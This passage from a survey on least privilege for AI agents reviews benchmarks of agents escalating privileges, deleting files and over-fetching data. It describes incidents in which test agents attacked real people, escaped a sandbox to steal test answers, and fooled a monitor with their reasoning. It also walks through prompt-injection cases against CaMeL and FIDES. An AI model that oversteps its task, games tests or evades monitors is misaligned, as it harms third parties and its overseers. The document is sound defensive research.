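These systems can also be combined with fixed rules. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the operator's policy prohibits. Progent handles this by applying an organisation's general rules first, and a policy written for one task can't allow anything those rules forbid.

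The expiry of permissions gets less attention than it deserves. Suppose a firm lets its bookkeeping agent read payroll records to prepare an annual tax return and leaves the permission in place afterwards. The agent could open those records the next month and every call would pass the check, although no current task needs them. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures how long grants outlast their use, distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over a grant's lifetime. MiniScope's option to allow a scope permanently is the most exposed to this problem, because it relies on the user remembering to revoke the permission.

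### Predicting what a task needs

All four systems need an estimate of what a task requires, and that estimate can be too broad or too narrow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that project would be much safer, but the user might next ask the assistant to repair the code, and then to work on a different project.

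*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested how well models predict the permissions a task needs. It used AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks for which people had reviewed the correct file permissions. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions that the tasks needed and also granted ones that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be more cautious is therefore not enough, since it might grant fewer dangerous permissions but leave out more necessary ones.

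The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose scopes for a plan they could already see, which is easier than predicting the scopes from a request. Commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's choice 70% to 83% of the time. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed only 3% to 12% more operations than the solver's, so many of its errors were probably small. A small excess can still matter if it allows deletion.

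Sometimes no single grant is the smallest that a task requires. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. He counted one grant as smaller than another only if the larger one allowed all the same operations and more. By this standard, about 30% of the tasks he generated for Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's office products, had two or more smallest grants. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. He built the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't show how often a working agent would face the problem.

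One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, the company's data analysis service. One permission that is sufficient for this task allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to the data. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. MiniScope's rule would select the first because it allows fewer operations, but a firm more worried about damage than secrecy would choose the second. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This is sensible for a permission that an agent will hold for months, but it would be tiresome for every small task.

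One reply to the objection is that the permissions a task requires are easier to predict for an agent than for an employee. Organisations traditionally gave an employee permissions for a whole job, because nobody could reset them for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when someone assigns the task. The reply works for a request such as "summarise the open issues in this project", where the text contains most of the information the software needs.

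This approach works less well when the request refers to instructions stored elsewhere. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) discusses tasks such as "read this file and follow the instructions", where the agent can't tell what the task requires until it opens the file. The paper suggests that the agent look up such references first and then submit a complete task for authorisation. But this would let the file's author influence the agent's permissions. CapScope prevents this by fixing the maximum permissions before the agent reads anything. Unless the user checks the completed task, an attacker could add instructions to the file that require the permissions they want.

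Another reply is to start with a narrow grant and let it grow temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and an outer limit set by its owner. The agent can borrow extra permissions within that limit for a fixed time, drawing on a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, and so do repeated requests. When the time or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline. If it keeps needing the same extra permission, the owner can consider adding it to the baseline. This would correct some wrong predictions without leaving wide permissions in place, but the proposal is not backed by experiments. The budget also limits how much access an attacker can obtain over time, but a single borrowed permission may be enough to do the damage.

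For recurring tasks, a developer can test which permissions an agent needs instead of predicting them. *Aletheia* (2026) examines the rules that a software project gives to coding agents, some of which request permissions for suspicious reasons. It removes a requested permission, has the agent repeat the task and checks whether the resulting program still passes its tests. If it does, the task didn't need the permission. A firm could test its bookkeeping agent's monthly routine in the same way, using copies of its accounts. The result is only as reliable as the tests. A permission that the agent needs once a year, for example to correct a rejected tax payment, would look unnecessary in the other months.

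The harm done by a grant that is too narrow also depends on the model. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. A model that responds to a refusal by finding a permitted route can work under a tight policy, while one that repeats the same request wastes time, as CapScope's did. A firm will usually notice a grant that is too narrow sooner than one that is too wide, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default. It should therefore start with the narrower grant when a mistake would be hard to undo.

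## Whether agents use more power than a task needs

An agent's permissions set the most it may do, but the agent still decides how much of that authority to use. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to correct the date on one invoice. The agent might write directly to the accounts database when the ordinary correction form would do. It might correct the date and then delete supplier records that look outdated. Or, if it can't find the right date, it might try to break into the supplier's system to get it.

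These are different failures. In the first, the agent chooses a stronger tool than it needs, in the second it does more than the user asked, and in the third it acts on people or systems outside the task. None requires an attacker, so defences against prompt injection offer little protection.

### Choosing the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents choose tools with more power than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers, such as administrator access or a way around an approval check. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked this, because using a stronger tool would be reasonable if the weaker ones couldn't do the job.

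Let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and p(t) the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if

p(ℓ) < p(h) for some tool ℓ in U

The agent has up to five turns. Its calls to ordinary tools can return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The benchmark's score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

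Six of the eleven models used more power than the task needed in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models were more likely to take administrator access or skip a safety check than to extend an action to more users or systems.

Errors made agents much more likely to use a stronger tool than the task needed. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

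Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and found that the score misses a lot of unnecessary escalation. The score excludes escalation after an agent has tried all three ordinary tools once, but the agent still doesn't need a stronger tool then, because every ordinary tool works on the second attempt. Kimi K2.5 escalated before that point in 18.0% of scenarios but used a stronger tool at some stage in 87.3%.

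When the researchers ran three small models without any errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed at first. This suggests that the harness could simply retry a failed call before reporting the error to the model, which would remove the errors altogether on this benchmark. Real outages can last longer than a few retries, and in those cases the agent should tell the user.

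Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. A firm would most want the agent to try the ordinary tools again, but it may well prefer an unfinished task to a direct write into its personnel database.

### Labelling tools by their power

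Agents might choose stronger tools because they don't know which tools are stronger. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description that gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system and are rated 3 or 4. The stronger tools, including one that writes directly to the database, are rated 8 or 9.

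The researchers compared these labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table shows percentages of all scenarios. "Early" means the agent used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one, and "safe" means it completed the task without ever using a stronger tool.

| Model | Early, no help | Early, labels | Early, instruction | Early, both | Safe, no help | Safe, both |
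|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
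| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Privilege labels reduced early escalation in every model that did it often. Notes in the same format about a tool's response time did not, and they raised DeepSeek's rate to 30.7%, so the reduction must have come from the information about privilege.

For most models, however, labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool. Without labels, Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool to publish an article and then switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to the same stronger one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. The labels don't advise retrying, which probably explains much of the difference.

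Llama's figures look better than they are, because with labels it often called tools that didn't exist, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. None of the eight models was among the newest in October 2026, so current ones may escalate less.

The labels also need to come from a trustworthy source. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the two small Qwen models responded to the labels almost as strongly as before. Models can evidently follow labels that are partly wrong, and an attacker who controls a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost.

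### Doing more than the user asked

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, studied agents that look up private information nobody asked for. A customer who asks a banking agent for a current balance needs one call to one tool, but the agent may also retrieve savings, card details and past transactions. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight fields, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each field. Two annotators determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal words of each request. The main measure is

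scope inflation = (number of tools called) / (number of tools needed)

All seven models called more tools than necessary on average, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Most requests needed very few tools, so the excess was about 0.7 calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the necessary tools than any other model, so its low ratio isn't a sign of special restraint.

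The wording of the request mattered most. Each request had precise, moderate and vague versions that all needed the same tools. Agents called almost exactly as many tools as needed for precise requests and 2.7 times as many as needed for vague ones.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple cost model. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a tool is necessary, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unnecessary one. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost when

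θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If leaving out a necessary tool seems nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. This explanation also fits the findings that adding tools increased excess tool use until there were about 24 tools, when it levelled off, and that changing the randomness of the language model's output had no clear effect. But the researchers don't claim that language models actually weigh costs this way.

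People rated 340 extra calls and judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was lower for vague requests (63.9%) than for precise ones (93.3%), because the agent sometimes anticipated the user's next question when the request was vague.

The researchers tried five changes to the prompt. Only one, a list of exactly the permitted tools, reduced the excess without making agents miss necessary tools. In practice, somebody would have to work out that list in advance. When the list contained extra tools, agents used them roughly in proportion to their number. Having the agent restate the user's intent did not help. Encouraging it to ask for clarification nearly eliminated the excess, but the agent then called only 74% of the necessary tools, partly because the test counted a question as a failure to act.

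A method called SelfAudit has the agent justify each planned call using the user's words and then remove the calls it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests, justification alone raised scope inflation from 2.28 to 2.42. Removal alone lowered it to 1.74, and the two together lowered it to 1.68. Removal is the useful step because an agent asked to justify a call can usually find a reason.

Unrequested changes can do more damage than unrequested lookups. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks with opportunities to overstep. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder. Two files are obvious rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in this example deleted the backup.

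How often agents overstepped depended heavily on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so asking may not fully explain the gap. Agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, so the extra caution didn't obviously reduce the work done, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

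A human check of 50 runs suggests that about a quarter of the runs the software flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, reports an overstepping rate of 19.51% across 20 combinations of agent and model. It searches for scenarios likely to provoke overstepping, so this rate shouldn't be used as an estimate for everyday use.

### Acting outside the task

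In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking so it could measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people.

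Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

These figures come from one exercise under unusual conditions. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. In other runs, though, agents that had the instructions they needed still went outside the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need this instruction. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

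Anthropic examined the same uncertainty in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents. In each, a model under test was wrongly told in a prompt that it had no internet access, and then attacked real outside systems. The company at first accepted the models' stated belief that everything was simulated, but later concluded that they had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real.

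This conclusion rests partly on rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. With stronger signs that the environment was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single results without the preceding history, recognised a real system far more often. The task history therefore seems to have biased how the model interpreted the evidence.

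Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test.

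### Instructions, training and access

Vague instructions are a good explanation for unnecessary lookups, because when Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording, the number of unnecessary lookups changed too. They are a weaker explanation for the other failures, since the tasks in ToolPrivBench were clear and agents still escalated when a tool failed.

Results are mixed on whether stating limits explicitly keeps agents within them. Qu and colleagues took 76 hand-picked tasks in Claude Code and removed a passage about what the user had agreed to. Overstepping rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When they varied other features of the tasks as well, the effect on one of these models shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. A clear limit might have stopped Opus 4.7, but it might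 not have stopped Mythos 5, which had already ignored a good deal of evidence.

Agents may look for another route when the proper one fails because training rewards them for completing tasks. OpenAI found some direct evidence of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that they sometimes received a reward for it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI described the main model in the incident as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". An agent's memory of finished tasks can also teach it to look for other routes.

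To test the effect of training more directly, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. The company still found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of that model's training episodes early on to 2.0% later, whereas steady reinforcement should have made them more common.

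Wide access is the easiest of these causes to remove. The agents in AISI's test could not have reached the public without internet access. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents began in different ways but nobody was monitoring the agents properly in any of them. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds people responsible: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

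That is a fair point about hacking tests, but it doesn't apply to the bank balance or the folder of old files, where nobody asked for anything harmful. Access also can't explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulation of an impossible hacking task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between the models is more informative than the exact rates, which mean little because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and whenever they did harm they had correctly said that the situation was fake.

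### What training can add

A harness can block a tool, but if a job sometimes requires a powerful tool, the agent has to judge when to use it. Training can improve that judgement. Yang and colleagues rewarded models most for completing a task with ordinary tools, less for escalating to more powerful ones after a serious attempt, and least for escalating immediately. After this training, Qwen3-8B escalated early in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%, with almost no loss on general tests.

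Ordinary safety training doesn't have the same effect. When one small Qwen model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of early escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests seems to be largely separate from its tendency to choose less powerful tools for acceptable ones.

In Tu and Tu (2026), *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, the training covers whole tasks on a command line and with outside tools. Software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of power: changing data, running programs, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect and permanence. For a whole task, z is the list of the highest scores reached and z_req the list that the task requires. The excess is

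Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

with each kind of power compared separately. If a user only wants a suggested repair for a program, any change to a file is excess, but a task that copies records into a database may change data without penalty. The reward is higher for finishing the task with proper evidence, and lower for excess and for attempts that the software had to block.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. Safe success, which requires finishing the task without excess, rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this improvement came from finishing more tasks rather than from restraint. Of the 988 additional safe runs out of 2,896, 879 came from more tasks being finished and only 109 from fewer being finished with excess. The result is also from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% in a preliminary test.

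Training cut the share of runs in which the agent used more power than the task needed from 4.56% to 0.79%, or about eight in every 1,000. On ToolPrivBench, where the tools were unfamiliar, training alone only lowered the rate from 45.2% to 45.0%. Instructing the trained model to use the least power lowered its rate to 37.9%. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, lowered it to 26.7% with the same instruction. So the model learned to avoid excess power mainly in situations like those it had practised, and Tu and Tu conclude that it still needs permission checks and a sandbox.

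Developers may also accept less restraint in a model to make it more pleasant to use. Anthropic built training tasks in which the model met a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only by accepting that it couldn't finish. It left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released model averaged about 4.1.

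Outside checks that rely on a model's judgement can fail too. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because it judged from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A fixed block on outside connections avoids this problem, but someone has to configure it correctly, which nobody had done in Anthropic's tests.

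When such a barrier fails, the model's own restraint may be the only remaining safeguard. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped at once. When the researchers reran parts of that episode, the model usually continued the attack.

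## Harm from combinations of permitted actions

Checking an agent's permissions one at a time can miss a danger that comes from using them together. A bookkeeping agent might have permission to read the firm's mail, read web pages and send messages, which are all routine tasks for a bookkeeper. A web page about tax deadlines could contain an instruction to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address. If the agent follows it, every tool call is permitted, but the recipient can take over the account.

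Removing web access wouldn't solve the problem, because the stranger could put the same line in an email. The firm has to consider what the agent can do with its tools in combination.

### Rules about combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A tool for reading email supplies both private data and text from strangers. A tool that only opens web pages can also send data out, because the agent can put a password into the address it requests. An agent with only these two tools may therefore meet all three conditions, even though neither tool is designed to send messages.

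Willison lists over a dozen products with this weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. GitHub's official tool server had all three ingredients by itself, since it could read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish changes. Willison describes a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Instructions that researchers hid in tiny text on a web page could make the agent collect credentials and visit a malicious site to deliver them.

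Companies usually fixed these vulnerabilities by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do that for users who connect tools from several suppliers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages. Willison advises these users never to give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar advice into a design rule with broader categories. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working alone should have at most two of these properties in a session:

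- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's private messages. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it where there is no sensitive data, or require a person to check its drafts to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient.

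The rule has exceptions. An agent may have all three properties if it is supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. It may also start a new session with an empty context, but this helps only if no memory note carries the stranger's text into it. An agent can sometimes change which of the properties it has within a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

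Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An agent with no private data could still do damage if it followed a stranger's instructions to delete posts from a public forum. Meta's second category includes sensitive systems, so it covers some of these cases. Meta also presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection, and says it doesn't replace least privilege.

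Both rules apply to the whole agent, so they rule out many useful designs. An assistant that reads strangers' mail, checks a private calendar and replies by itself breaks both, even if it would never put anything private in a reply.

### A request through CaMeL

Information-flow control is more precise. It labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where the data may go or what it may influence. An agent can then have all three ingredients, as long as the harness keeps particular data away from particular actions.

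CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use two models, in which a privileged model plans the work without seeing untrusted text and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. With a rule that emails may go only to trusted recipients, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

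1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps the notes in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a name. An instruction hidden in the notes can change these answers, but it can't call a tool.
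4. The software labels both answers as derived from the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks the address. If the user's settings list it as trusted, the email goes out. Otherwise the software asks the user.

If an attacker had put a false address in the notes, Willison's earlier design would have sent the document there, even though its plan was correct. CaMeL catches the false address at the last step.

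The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives the salary list. A rule about recipients would miss this. CaMeL's labels can also record who may read a piece of data, however, so another rule could stop the agent from sending Bob a file he isn't allowed to see. (CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but they describe data and don't grant a permission.)

The design can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the notes.

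The main drawback is that somebody must write and maintain the rules, and users must answer questions when the rules don't settle a case. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both burdens and don't regard prompt injection as solved. A plan written in advance also works poorly when a user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file it hasn't opened, as does a grant predicted in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the drop in tasks completed with CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark as comparatively modest. Microsoft's tests of a related system on the same benchmark show in more detail where such losses come from.

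### FIDES and the spread of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. The planning model sees trusted tool results, but the harness replaces untrusted ones with a variable name, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents.

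When labeled texts are combined, the result keeps the restrictions on each of them. It is untrusted if any part is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Before an action with consequences, the harness can check that the action was based on trusted data and that every recipient may read the data being sent.

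An agent's next step sometimes depends on untrusted text, such as whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can ask a quarantined model that question and accept only "yes" or "no". An answer this short can't contain an injected instruction, although a stranger's email can still cause a "yes". Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them.

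The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when not under attack. The last column gives the number of successful attacks in a separate test, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
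| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. By hiding untrusted data, FIDES completed 50% with checks, still about 34 percentage points below the basic agent without them. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the hidden variables better and raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

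The absence of successful attacks is less impressive because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write, so it could easily trust one of those places by mistake.

A common objection to this approach is that labels spread until the agent can no longer do useful work, and the basic agent's results support this. It treats the whole conversation as untrusted once it reads one untrusted message, and its success on Slack tasks falls from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES does better because most untrusted text never enters the conversation.

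Some of the remaining failures were model errors. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list made the conversation untrusted. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. The rules caused other failures by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. A better model can't remove that conflict, so the user has to approve the payment or decide to trust the file.

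The checks also allow some leaks. Suppose an agent reads a confidential decision to close an office and then books a removal van. The booking contains no confidential text, but anyone who sees it can guess the decision. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would mean banning nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

### Secure agents that are unsafe together

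Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a CaMeL orchestrator delegates work to two other CaMeL agents, one that reads a database and one that sends notifications. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. An attacker had planted a database entry containing an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

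The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans because both stored the entry in a variable. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the summary as part of a trusted instruction. The agent then added an email to its plan and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

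Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted values separately, so the receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates differ little, so the benchmark's attacks seldom crossed from one agent to another in this way. The applicant example is better evidence of what an attacker who knows the system could do. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

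### From permissions to effects

Two plans that use only permitted tools can differ greatly in what they disclose. An agent could draft an expense report on the user's computer, or it could get the same report by uploading the receipts to an outside analysis service. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that the second plan might have exactly the permissions it needs and still disclose the receipts unnecessarily.

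One proposed way to limit harm from combinations of permitted actions is to grant an agent effects instead of tools. An effect specifies an action, the thing it acts on, any recipients and any amount. For example, an agent preparing a report on expenses might be allowed to read this quarter's receipts and disclose the summary to Alice, the user's manager. In Miller's terms, such a grant limits authority instead of permission.

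To enforce the grant, the harness needs to know what each tool call might do. An effect contract is a signed list of a call's possible effects, including those on third parties. If κ(c) is the contract for call c and C is the set of granted effects, the harness runs the call only when

κ(c) ⊆ C

It also checks the other conditions in the grant, such as limits on where data may flow, and refuses any call without a known contract. Wei and Xiong prove five results about this model, each of which depends on assumptions:

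| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Delegation never increases authority. | Each agent passes on a narrower or equal grant, and every checkpoint verifies the signed grant and its conditions. |
| Data cannot widen authority. | Grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel that ordinary data can't enter, and every call goes through the check. |
| Every effect that occurs is within the grant. | Each contract lists everything its call can do, and every effect passes a checkpoint. |
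| Agents that share a budget never exceed it. | The harness checks and reserves money in one indivisible step, the record of spending is always available, and a retry can't count as a new purchase. |
| A series of systems enforces every restriction. | Each system passes on labels and conditions without changing their meaning. |

The second result matters most for prompt injection. Suppose one of the receipts contains the words "also copy Bob", and the model proposes an email to him. The contract for that call lists a disclosure to Bob, which is not in C, so the harness refuses the call. As with CapScope's fixed ceiling, the receipt cannot change what the harness allows.

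Data can still influence anything the grant leaves open. If the user had allowed the agent to send the summary to either Alice or Bob, the receipt could have led the agent to choose Bob. It could also make the agent repeat a permitted action or stop early. The result covers only effects listed in the contracts, so a call with an unlisted effect can pass the check and still do something the user never allowed.

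The hardest part of the proposal is making sure that contracts are truthful. A mail service might copy every message to an outside archive, or Alice's address might forward to her whole team. Wei and Xiong admit that contracts for closed outside services would have to come from suppliers' declarations, observed behaviour and comparisons between versions, none of which proves that a contract is complete. When a call's effects can't be described precisely, the contract has to be broad, such as "may disclose this to anyone", and the harness will refuse the call, which is safe but blocks useful work much as labels do.

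This problem is more serious for some tools than for others. A firm could write an accurate contract for its own payment tool, but would struggle to write one for a command line or an unfamiliar website.

Nobody has yet measured the model in operation. Wei and Xiong specify it and propose six measures for testing it, but they report no trials and don't estimate the resources it would need. The proofs are short and follow almost directly from the assumptions. A designer can use them to see which guarantee fails when an assumption does, but they aren't evidence that the assumptions hold. Some clearly don't hold at present. The fifth result needs labels, for which the Model Context Protocol has no standard field. Wei and Xiong also cite a survey of 7,973 working tool servers in which about 41% offered tools without checking who was calling.

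### A budget that two agents share

Suppose a user wants to spend no more than €100 on a trip. One sub-agent books a hotel and another books trains. Either might need most of the money, so the harness gives each a limit of €100. Both spend the full amount, and the trip costs €200 although neither agent broke its limit. Limits of €50 each would prevent this, but they would also rule out a €70 hotel and a €30 train ticket.

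A shared limit works better, but the harness must reserve the money before each purchase. If it only looked up how much the agents had already spent, two requests at the same moment would both find a total of zero, and both would go through. Wei and Xiong's rule for a budget B is

reserved + spent ≤ B

When the hotel agent requests €100, the harness checks the rule and reserves the money in a single step. When the train agent then requests €100, the harness rejects the request because the total would be €200. If the hotel booking fails, the harness releases the money and the train agent can try again.

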